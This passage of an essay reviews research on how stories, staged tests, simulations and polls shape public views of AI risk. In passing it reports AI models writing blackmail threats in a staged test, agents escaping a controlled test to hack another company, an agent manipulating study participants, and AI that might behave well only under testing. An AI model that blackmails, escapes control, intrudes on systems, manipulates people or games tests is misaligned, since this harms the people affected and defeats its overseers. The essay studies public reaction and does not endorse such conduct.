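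Participants knew there was an even chance that the verdict was about a different company. They gave one estimate before finding out whether it was and another afterwards, and accurate estimates improved their chances of a $30 bonus. If the verdict turned out to be about another company, they had learned nothing and their second estimate should have returned to 50%.

Among people who had seen only the verdict, estimates stayed an average of 1.3 percentage points away from 50%, in the direction of the verdict. When there had also been a speech, they stayed 4.2 points away. By Laplace's rule, one positive evaluation of the right company would justify raising the estimate from 1/2 to 2/3, or by 16.7 points. A speech about the wrong company therefore still had about a quarter of the influence that a relevant verdict should have had.

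Follow-up experiments make it unlikely that participants simply overlooked the correction. The speech still had an effect when the correction appeared on the same screen as the question, and when participants had to confirm that they had read it. In the version that most resembles reading about a staged test, 1,000 people learned before seeing the information that it was about another company. The speeches still moved their estimates by 3.5 points, compared with 0.5 for the bare verdicts.

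Musolff and colleagues think a speech changes people's starting point without their noticing. Praise for a company's leaders brings other good companies to mind, so the company seems promising before participants weigh the verdict. Suppose this raises a participant's estimate from 50% to 54%, and the verdict then raises it to 62%. On learning that the verdict was about another company, the participant subtracts the 8 points it added and stops at 54%, which now feels like their starting point.

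Some of the evidence fits this explanation. People said they could picture a company more vividly after an irrelevant speech than after an irrelevant verdict. When they described the company aloud, their tone of voice differed about twice as much between good and bad verdicts if there had been a speech. Many participants admitted that the irrelevant speech had influenced them, but even those who denied it stayed about 1 point away from 50%. ECONtribute's *Why we prefer stories to statistics* (2026), a summary from the researchers' institute, goes further, saying the brain processes false descriptions as if they were real experiences. A shift of 4 points and a change in tone are limited evidence for that claim.

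The researchers also tried speeches that contained only dry facts, such as that the company sold software and had several offices. These had no significant effect beyond the verdict's, which suggests that praise and criticism matter more than detail. But dry details may still have some influence, because the 95% confidence interval for their effect extended to 2.4 points, about as large as the effect of the original speeches in writing.

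### Fact, fiction or fake

The speeches were false only in that they described another company. In *The Influence of Paratext on Narrative Persuasion*, Appel and Malečkar varied what people believed about the truth of the story itself. In an experiment with 186 people, some read a story labelled as non-fiction, fiction or fake, and the rest read a story on an unrelated subject. "Fake" meant that the author had made up the events and claimed they were true.

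The story changed people's beliefs whether it was labelled non-fiction, fiction or fake. The label made some difference, and the gap between non-fiction and fake was wider among people who enjoy thinking hard. The story also seemed to persuade people more under the fiction label than under the fake label, apparently because they became more absorbed in the story.

Appel and Malečkar review earlier experiments in which a story persuaded people no more when they thought it was news than when they thought it was fiction. In one experiment, even calling the story a dream made no difference. Readers may not take "fiction" to mean "untrue". Students asked about this agreed that authors often invent facts to suit a plot, but neither agreed nor disagreed that readers should assume information in fiction is false.

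Evidence from larger reviews is less clear. *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives on beliefs, attitudes, intentions* (Braddock and Dillard, 2016) combined 37 results on beliefs from 7,376 people. Encountering a story correlated at 0.17 with holding beliefs that fit it, which corresponds to a difference of about 0.35 standard deviations. Results were mixed on whether it mattered if the story was fiction. According to The Decision Lab's *Can stories change us?*, non-fiction had a significant effect on beliefs and fiction did not.

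This doesn't prove that fiction is weaker, because the difference between a significant result and a non-significant one may not itself be significant. The studies also used different stories about different subjects. Experiments that label the same story in different ways test the question better, but they need many participants. With 186 people in four groups, Appel and Malečkar could easily have missed a modest effect of the label.

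*The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) covers 77 experiments with films, television series and radio dramas. Audiences' beliefs moved 0.32 standard deviations toward the message, and their behavior moved 0.21, relative to people who saw or heard nothing relevant. Effects were smaller in everyday settings than in laboratories and online. In the 14 experiments that compared a drama with a plain message of the same content, the drama had no significant advantage.

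Rahmani and colleagues suggest that the main strength of dramas may be that people choose to watch them. If so, the forum writers who hope that films and games will warn people about AI may be right, but for a different reason than they suppose. Even if a film persuaded each viewer no more than a clear explanation would, it could reach millions of people who would never open a safety report.

### When people forget it was a test

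Readers who discount a story at first may find it more persuasive later, because they forget the reason to doubt it sooner than they forget the story. The psychologist Carl Hovland and two colleagues described this "sleeper effect" in 1949.

For example, suppose that a story about an AI agent raises a reader's estimate of some danger by 10 points, but knowing that it was staged lowers the estimate by 7, for a net rise of 3. Two weeks later, the story alone would add only 6 points, but the reader has almost forgotten that it was staged, so knowing this subtracts only 1. The net rise is now 5 points, although the reader has learned nothing new.

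Pratkanis, Greenwald and colleagues distinguish this from a weaker pattern, the relative sleeper effect. In that pattern, a message from a doubtful source never gains influence, but the same message from a trusted source loses influence faster, until the two are about equally persuasive. In the example, this would happen if the story alone added only 4 points after two weeks. The reader who knew it was staged would stay at 3, while a reader who thought it was real would fall from 10 to 4.

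Appel and Richter (2007), in *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time*, gave 81 people either an unrelated story or a fictional one that contained true and false claims about the real world. Earlier experiments of this kind used false claims such as that brushing your teeth is bad for your gums, which characters mentioned in passing in a story about a student's kidnapping. The false claims in Appel and Richter's story had a large effect on the beliefs of people who answered questions immediately and a larger one on those of people who answered two weeks later. Readers were less sure of their beliefs right after the story, but not two weeks later, as if the false claims had by then become ordinary knowledge.

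A study of 81 people, some of whom read the unrelated story, is weak evidence that a story's effect changes over time. The experiments that Rahmani and colleagues reviewed found effects of similar size immediately and after a delay, so stories probably keep much of their influence but don't usually gain more.

The sleeper effect also differs from the problem Musolff and colleagues found. Their participants knew that the speech was irrelevant when they gave their estimates, but couldn't fully correct for it. In the sleeper effect, people stop correcting because they have forgotten that they need to. A clear notice at the top of an article about the blackmail test might prevent this if readers remembered it, but it wouldn't enable them to correct fully.

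### How much a staged test should change a reader's mind

Participants in the company experiments should have ignored the irrelevant speeches completely, but readers shouldn't dismiss the blackmail test in the same way, because only the office was invented. The models really did write the threats, and the researchers didn't know beforehand how often they would, whereas a novelist decides what a robot in a novel does.

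How much a reader should learn from this depends on how likely the result would have been if agents were safe in real offices. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that current agents would blackmail someone in a real office if they had a strong enough motive. If they would, the reader expects the test to show blackmail 90% of the time. If they wouldn't, the test might still show it 45% of the time, because researchers were looking for failures or because the model took the setting for a story. By Bayes' rule, the result should raise the reader's 20% to

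(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.45) = 33%

These numbers are invented, but they show what people disagree about when they argue over a staged test. A skeptic who says researchers could have made any model do this thinks the 45% should be nearer 90%. If both figures were 90%, the test would be no evidence about real offices, and the reader's estimate should stay at 20%. But someone who dismisses the test only because Kyle Johnson is fictional has given no reason to change either number.

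The invented details, such as the executive's name and the text of his emails, are not evidence about agents, but the company experiments suggest that such details could still influence readers. A reader whose estimate rises from 20% to 40% may have both learned from the model's behavior and been swayed by the story, and would find it hard to tell how much each contributed.

### Simulating the odds

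Simulated experience means going through an artificial version of a risk rather than reading about it. Hertwig and Wulff raise two possible uses for it, teaching people the odds of an event and conveying what the event feels like.

According to Hertwig and Wulff, Kaufmann and colleagues ran a 2013 experiment in which students at a German university divided $100 between a safe fund and a risky one. Some students read the expected return of each division they considered. Others used a program that drew possible returns at random from a distribution based on historical data and added each one to a graph. The students who used the program understood the expected return better and estimated the chance of a loss more accurately. They also put more money into the risky fund.

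The program combined sampling with a graph, so this comparison alone doesn't show which of them helped. But simulating a risk needn't frighten people. Students who used the program saw the risky fund do well as often as it really would, and they found it more attractive than students who had only read about it did.

A simulation can also show people how unlikely something is. Hertwig and Wulff describe a dice game that lets people experience the odds of winning South Africa's national lottery. Those odds are about 1 in 10 million, the same as rolling nine dice and getting nine sixes. Anyone who tries this for a few minutes will better understand how small that chance is.

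Nobody can build an equivalent for misbehavior by AI agents, because nobody knows the odds. If researchers made failures common enough to see in a short session, participants would probably learn the wrong odds. Researchers could instead simulate the event itself, as has been done with floods.

### Virtual floods

*After the virtual flood* (Botzen and Blasch, 2022) describes an experiment in which 108 people from the Amsterdam area experienced a flood through a virtual-reality headset. They first stacked sixteen sandbags in front of a house, then stood in its dry living room and watched garbage bins float down the street. Finally, they explored the neighbors' house, which had no sandbags, and used a flashlight to look at the water and floating objects in the dark living room.

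Afterwards they played a game about owning a house for 25 years, with a 1% chance of a flood each year, or 22% over the whole period. They could spend some of their savings to reduce flood damage, and one randomly chosen player would receive 1% of their final balance in real money. Of those who had experienced the virtual flood, 14% spent nothing, compared with 25% of 276 people who played the game online without experiencing the flood first. The virtual-flood group also spent significantly more overall.

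The researchers didn't assign people to the two groups at random, so the simulated flood may not be the only reason the laboratory group spent more. That group came to a laboratory during the coronavirus pandemic, while the other took part online from home. The people at home described themselves as slightly more averse to risk, though, which should have led them to spend more. The simulation also showed people how to protect a house with sandbags, so they might have responded to that information rather than to the flood. But they expressed no more confidence than the online group that protective measures work or that they could carry them out.

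Four weeks later, 78 of the participants played the game again. They seemed to spend less than before, but the difference was not statistically significant, and their spending was no longer significantly higher than the online group's. The sample was too small to show whether the effect had lasted, shrunk or disappeared. The participants also reported no more flood protection in their own homes than they had earlier, so there is no sign that the game changed what they did at home.

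Forty-four percent of participants found the virtual flood less severe than they had expected, and they spent less in the game than the others did. They may have been less inclined to spend anyway. But Botzen and Blasch note that a disappointing simulation could leave people less careful than they would have been without it, which should concern anyone planning a demonstration.

In a larger experiment, reported in *Virtual Flood Experience Enhances Preparedness Through Emotional and Neural Engagement*, Fujimi, Kochiyama and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned residents of Osaka to see either official flood maps or nine short computer-generated videos of flooded streets, shown as someone standing there would see them. Experts in weather, water and coastal engineering helped match the videos to the floods that the city's maps predict. Before and after, everyone rated their intention to take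 precautions, such as packing an emergency bag or buying insurance, on a 6-point scale.

Roughly 250 people saw the flood videos and as many saw the maps. Those who saw the videos were much more afraid, by 1.26 standard deviations. Their intentions rose by 0.45 points, compared with 0.27 for the maps. That difference is only 0.21 standard deviations, which means about 58% of people who saw the videos had a larger increase than the average person who saw the maps. Worry about flooding at home and estimates of how likely a flood was did not rise significantly more with the videos than with the maps.

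Fujimi and colleagues found that fear accounted for the effect on intentions. In a separate study that scanned the brains of 45 people, videos of floods activated the right amygdala, a region linked to fear, more than videos of the same streets on a sunny day did. Maps with and without floods produced no such difference. But the researchers could not change fear on its own, so something else about the videos could have raised both fear and intentions. They also measured intentions right after the videos, and intending to buy insurance is much easier than buying it.

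### Taking part or only watching

The Osaka residents only watched, while the participants in Amsterdam carried sandbags and walked through a house. The two experiments can't show whether watching or taking part works better, because they measured different things and compared their simulations with different alternatives.

Some of the research that Botzen and Blasch review is more directly relevant. In a 2020 study, American adults who went through a virtual-reality simulation about influenza became more concerned about infecting others, and more willing to get vaccinated, than people who saw a video or an illustrated version on a tablet. In another study, a virtual kitchen fire led people to take more precautions than written instructions did. The researchers measured precautions by whether participants spent their payment for taking part on a fire blanket and whether they took home fire-safety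 leaflets.

In a third study, participants played a game about a polluted river. An interactive version, in which the pollution depended on their efforts to clean it up, increased support for environmental policy after the experiment. It also made people feel more able to protect the environment, so they may have supported the policy because they had seen that something could be done, rather than because pollution alarmed them more.

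None of these experiments involved AI, but a similar demonstration could. An official could play the executive in a mock office, give an agent access to an inbox, and then receive the threatening email in person. To test whether taking part made a difference, researchers would have to compare officials who did this with others who watched a recording or read an account of the same events. They would also need a group whose agent behaved well, because spending an hour with an agent could change people's views even if nothing went wrong.

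### Two predictions for staged AI tests

The first prediction is that knowing a test was staged will weaken its effect without removing it. People who read about the blackmail test as a test should be less alarmed than people who think the same events happened in a real office, but more alarmed than people who have read neither account. The research on stories supports this prediction fairly well, though the difference between the first two groups could be small, and it may shrink over several weeks if readers forget that the test was staged.

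The second prediction, that taking part in a simulation may affect people more than reading about one, is less certain. The flood, influenza and fire studies suggest it is right, but the effects may be small and may not last a month. Whether people become more or less cautious also depends on what they experience. An official who receives a threat from an agent may become more cautious about using one, while an official who tries an agent for an hour and sees it handle every email properly may become more willing to risk it, as the students in Kaufmann and colleagues' study became more willing to take risk after sampling the risky fund's returns.

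## How has public opinion responded to tests, real incidents and warnings about AI?

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 97 Americans read three warnings about AI in the first half of 2026. These were Anthropic's account of the blackmail test, an overview of catastrophic risks, and a newspaper article about Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who had left Google so that he could speak freely about the technology's dangers. Another 718 people read neutral explanations of language models or of recommendation systems, which suggest films and products. Everyone answered questions about AI before and after reading. The table shows the results for three opinions, each rated on a five-point scale.

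| Opinion | Average change after the three warnings | Average change in the four groups that read neutral texts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on society is positive | −0.40 | +0.05 to +0.13 |
| Testing can make AI safe | −0.32 | +0.13 to +0.27 |
| People could lose control of AI | −0.14 | −0.75 to −0.29 |

The first change is equivalent to two in five readers moving one step down the scale. The data were about 147,000 times as likely if the warnings changed this opinion as if they didn't. For the opinion about testing, the same comparison gives a ratio of 37.

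Reading three warnings about losing control of AI may have made people more concerned about it, although the last row seems to show the opposite. Agreement fell in every group because the questions after the reading made stronger claims than the ones before it, for example that people may be unable to turn off advanced AI. It fell least among people who had read the warnings. Hou and colleagues called the result inconclusive, but they compared these readers only with their own earlier answers, not with the other groups.

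The fall in confidence in testing is a little surprising, because readers could have taken the blackmail test as a sign that safety testing works. The overview of catastrophic risks may have lowered their confidence more than the blackmail did, because it warned that an AI system might behave well in tests and badly elsewhere, as Volkswagen's cars did with emissions.

The experiment can't separate the effect of the blackmail test from the effects of the other two texts. Hou and colleagues included the warnings only to check that a single session of reading could change anyone's views. They also asked their questions right after the reading, when people remembered it best and may have guessed what the researchers expected. Still, the readers knew that the blackmail test was staged, since Anthropic calls the scenarios artificial in its account and one of the comprehension questions was about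 this.

The main purpose of the experiment was to test whether describing AI in human terms, for instance by saying that a model "thinks", affects people's opinions. Critics often object to such wording because they believe it misleads the public. Half of the neutral texts used it and half avoided it, which made little or no difference.

### Headlines about extinction and about present harms

People can take a danger more seriously after reading about it, even if nothing like it has ever happened. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, run between February and June 2024, about a year before the blackmail test. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others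 read headlines about harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation, or about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that all the sets would match in style.

The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the rise was 0.31 points, but chance could explain that result once the researchers corrected for the number of tests they had run. The effect is real but small, equivalent to about a quarter of the readers moving up by one point.

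Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to know whether talk of extinction distracts people from harms that are happening now, a common criticism of such warnings. They found no consistent sign that it does. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed significance after correction. There was no drop in the third and largest experiment.

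In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than an existential catastrophe. It is reasonable to think that a harm that already occurs is more likely in the next ten years than one that has never occurred, so the ratings don't show that only real harm moves people or that they unfairly discount what they haven't seen.

When participants rated how significant each outcome would be if it occurred, they gave existential risks about the same score as present harms. This result is harder to defend because, taken literally, it makes a threat to humanity's survival no more serious than bias or misinformation. People may find such a catastrophe too hard to imagine to rate it differently, or they may give high scores to anything that sounds bad.

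### Experts and an interested audience

Experts may be harder to move than the general public. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed 1,090 people who work on or study machine learning, and 111 took part. They rated nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", before and after reading one of four passages, chosen at random. Three were warnings, one each by Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that did not mention catastrophe.

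The experts became slightly more concerned, but the change was not statistically significant, and no passage clearly worked better than the others. Field suggests that experts hold firm and coherent worldviews that a short text can't change. But only 87 people, about 22 per passage, stayed in the survey long enough to rate the statements again. With groups that small, an effect like the one Hoes and Gilardi found would almost certainly have gone unnoticed.

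Of the experts surveyed, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. The experts therefore weren't simply tired of hearing the arguments. Those who knew the idea better were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated, perhaps because the idea persuaded them or because worried people read more about the subject.

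None of the passages reported a real model doing anything like what happened in the blackmail test. One participant complained that a passage had "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". An expert who rejects a scenario for lack of evidence might respond differently to a test, which at least shows how an existing model behaved. Or the expert might look at the prompt and decide the result was unsurprising, as some forum writers predict.

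Views changed much more among people who attended an event about the danger. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on a survey of the audience at a talk and discussion at Harvard University. The median respondent put the chance of an existential catastrophe if AI development continues unimpeded at 50% before the event and 70% afterwards. People who already knew more about the subject changed their estimates less.

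This audience had chosen to attend a talk on AI risk and started out far more worried than most people, so its reaction is weak evidence of how the public would react. After an evening with the speakers, people may also have wanted to agree with them. But attendees did not have to suffer any harm to raise their estimate by 20 points.

### Being manipulated without noticing

The experiment in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) came closer to giving people first-hand experience of a misbehaving AI. Participants dealt with an AI agent that used manipulative tactics on them. Some saw these tactics exposed on screen during the conversation, while the others found out only when the researchers explained the study at the end.

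People who saw the tactics exposed trusted the agent's intentions much less, rating them 3.5 on average, compared with 5.0 in the other group, a difference of 0.84 standard deviations. When the researchers told everyone about the manipulation, trust fell in both groups, and on three of five questions it fell more among people who were just learning of it. By the end, both groups also trusted AI in general less, on nearly every question about it.

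All of these participants had been manipulated, but those who didn't notice it still thought fairly well of the agent until someone told them what it had done. Experiencing a harm may therefore change people's minds only once they have a description of it. This could matter more for AI than for floods, because people may never find out that their agent has deceived them.

The experiment had no group that only read about the manipulation, so it can't show whether being manipulated lowers trust more than reading about it does. None of the experiments above varied whether people believed an incident was staged or real, or whether it had harmed anyone.

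Hou and colleagues' method could easily be adapted to compare reactions to tests and real incidents. One group would read about the blackmail test, another would read about the same events presented as news from a real company, and a third would read something neutral. Researchers would have to deceive the second group and correct the story afterwards, and Musolff and colleagues' experiments suggest that the correction wouldn't fully work. Researchers could avoid the deception by using the attack on the matplotlib maintainer as the real case, but the two stories differ in too many details for a clean comparison.

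### The case for concrete messages

Some campaigners have concluded that warnings about extinction don't work. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that these warnings have failed to mobilize the public because people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate how fast exponential growth proceeds, and find it hard to engage with dangers unconnected to their own lives. The third reason is close to the popular claim about lived harm. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend talking about jobs and children instead.

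A survey in October 2025 tested 18 short messages about AI on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, each time choosing the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages. On average, messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk did worst.

The writers work in advocacy, and in their paper they use the test to confirm a case they have already made. That is a reason for some caution, but a more important limitation is that the method measures which messages people *think* are compelling. Collins and colleagues' experiments on vividness showed that such judgments can be wrong. The method also only ranks messages against each other, so one theme has to come last even if all six would persuade people.

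The results also fit the distinction between lived and unfamiliar harm less well than Trippenbach and colleagues suggest. They describe job loss as a tangible, lived risk, but American unemployment was only about 4% when they wrote, and few of the people who chose those messages can have lost a job to AI. Most were responding to a prediction about something they could easily imagine. In focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but rarely saw them as a reason for political action, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. One of the worst-performing messages about mental health was a personal story: "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore."

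Trippenbach and colleagues' figures on internet searches may be better evidence, because they show what people did. People in the US and elsewhere had rarely searched for "AI regulation", even after prominent scientists signed public statements about extinction. Searches rose in late August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots, including Adam Raine's. They had not risen comparably in May and June, when the blackmail test was in the news.

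This fits the claim that staged misbehavior moves people less than real harm does, but it doesn't show how people react to harm they experience themselves, since nearly everyone who searched had only read about the deaths. The two stories also differed in other ways. In the real case, a child had died and his parents were suing, and a lawsuit leads people to wonder what the law requires. Someone alarmed by the blackmail test might have searched for "AI blackmail" instead.

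One objection to Trippenbach and colleagues' argument is that *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, influenced the public even though there had never been a full nuclear war. They reply that people could connect the film with Hiroshima, Nagasaki and the bombing of cities in the Second World War, which many were old enough to remember. But most Americans who saw the film had never been bombed and knew about Hiroshima from photographs and school lessons, so the film built on harm they had only learned about secondhand. If the reply is right, staged AI tests may become more persuasive once the public has heard of similar real cases.

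### A break-in and a month of warnings

In one such case, in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) attributes this account to OpenAI, which also said that neither company knew about the break-in at first. The test had become a real intrusion, but the victim was a company, so few members of the public had reason to feel affected.

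In September, people inside the industry issued a series of warnings. A researcher left Anthropic over concerns that AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence. Evan Hubinger, a scientist who stayed at the company, put the chance of such a catastrophe within ten years at more than 10%. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk called for slower development of advanced AI, while President Trump played down the danger.

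Journalists covered the break-in and the warnings in the same weeks, and often in the same articles, so their effects on public opinion are hard to separate. Separate coverage would have allowed a useful comparison, because the break-in was a reported harm while the warnings described something that had not happened. If only real events affected opinion, the break-in should have had more effect.

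### What Americans told pollsters in September 2026

Three September polls measured public opinion after these events. The firm Public First questioned 2,064 American adults for Politico from September 13 to 15. Ipsos questioned 1,277 for Reuters over the four days ending September 20. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) came out on September 30.

| What the question measured | Answer | Poll |
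|---|---|---|
| Judged risk that advanced AI destroys humanity | 63% at least moderate, including 17% "almost certain" | Politico |
| Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned | Quinnipiac |
| AI's effect on society | 39% negative, 11% positive | Reuters/Ipsos |
| AI's effect on people's own daily lives | 53% more harm than good, 34% more good than harm | Quinnipiac |
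| Slower development of AI | 55% a good thing, 13% a bad thing | Reuters/Ipsos |
| Independent safety standards, even if they slow AI down | 86% in favor, 9% against | Quinnipiac |

Most of these people took the danger seriously and wanted rules, though hardly any of them had suffered harm from an AI agent. This suggests that the public can be alarmed without living through a disaster. But none of the questions was about what people had done, such as restricting an agent's access to their email.

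People can also strongly support a policy but have little interest in it. Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed about 10,000 people in five countries in June 2025, and respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, unemployment and several other problems. Someone who tells a pollster they favor safety standards may never think about them when deciding how to vote.

People also worried more about humans misusing AI than about misaligned agents. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, taken after agents had broken into a real company, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous agents doing so. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, so many seem to hold both fears.

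In Politico's poll, about half of respondents thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, while 26% thought the warnings are marketing meant to make AI products seem more powerful. Maury Shenk's suspicion about Anthropic's motives is therefore fairly common. People who share it have a reason to discount a company's account of a staged test besides the fact that the test was staged. The suspicion is less plausible when a company admits that its agents have hacked someone.

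The level of support for slowing down AI development depends on the options pollsters offer. When Politico asked respondents to choose between pausing development and continuing it, 48% chose to pause and 31% chose to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% wanted to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. Some people who choose a pause when given two options would evidently accept a slowdown instead.

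### Did opinion change?

A single poll shows how worried people are at one time. To find out whether an event made them more worried, pollsters need to ask the same question before and after it.

Reuters and Ipsos did this with their question about AI's effect on society. The share who called it negative was 36% in August and 39% in September, the highest since they began asking in March. But the September poll has a margin of error of 3 points. If the August poll had the same margin, the margin for the difference between them is

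√(3² + 3²) = 4.2 points

so a rise of 3 points could easily be due to chance. The headline that anxiety had hit a "new high" is accurate about the numbers, but the change in opinion behind it may be zero.

In March 2026, before the break-in and the warnings, Quinnipiac had asked whether AI would do more harm or good in people's daily lives, and the answers in September were little different. This is some evidence that six months of alarming news did not transform people's general view of AI. It is weaker evidence about misalignment, because a person can become much more afraid of autonomous agents without expecting them to do harm in their own daily life. Many people who already expected more harm than good in March may also have become more worried since, but their answer would be the same.

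Neither comparison goes back as far as the blackmail test. Reuters and Ipsos first asked their question ten months after the headlines about Claude Opus 4, so their polls can't show whether those headlines changed public opinion. Trippenbach and colleagues give the best indication of earlier opinion. They wrote in November 2025 that about 60% of people in various polls were concerned about losing control of AI, and that this share had held steady. If so, the blackmail test did not produce a large and lasting rise in concern. A small rise, or one that faded within weeks, would be hard to detect across polls that asked different questions.

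The difference between that 60% and the 73% whom Quinnipiac found to be concerned about human survival may not be due to the events of 2026. The 60% figure is about losing control of AI, while Quinnipiac asked about being wiped out by it. Quinnipiac's question was also easy to agree with, since a person only had to be "somewhat concerned" that future systems "could potentially" threaten humanity.

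### Why the polls can't identify a cause

Even a clear rise in concern would not show what had caused it. The break-in, the resignation and the calls for a slowdown all came within a few months, while Americans were also worrying about AI taking jobs and about noisy data centers near their homes, and an election campaign was under way. A person who tells a pollster that AI is bad for society may be thinking of any of these.

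Events can also offset each other. Suppose that the break-in raised the share of people with a negative view by 4 points, the warnings raised it by 2, and news of a medical advance lowered it by 3. A pollster would find a rise of 3 points, but couldn't tell from that total how much each event contributed, because the warnings alone could have caused the same rise. So the steady answers to Quinnipiac's question don't prove that the break-in had no effect.

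Gallagher could estimate the effect of flood news because some television markets covered a flood while others didn't. News about AI reaches the whole country at once, so there is no similar group to compare against. In the Reuters poll, 69% of respondents had followed the companies' calls for slower development, but comparing them with the other respondents could mislead, because people who follow such news are probably already more interested in AI, and perhaps more worried about it.

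A better method is to compare people who answered a survey the day before a company disclosed a break-in with people who answered the day after, but this depends on a survey happening to be under way at the time. The two groups should differ little except in what they have heard. To compare staged with real events, researchers would need at least two such surveys, one under way when news of a test breaks and one when news of a real incident breaks, with similar coverage of both.

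An ordinary poll could not measure the effect of suffering harm from AI firsthand. If 1 American in 1,000 had been seriously harmed by a misaligned agent, a sample of 1,277 people would include about one of them, and everyone else would know of such harm only from reports. To measure the effect, researchers would have to seek out victims, for example among the employees who had to deal with the break-in, and compare them with people at similar companies who only read about it.
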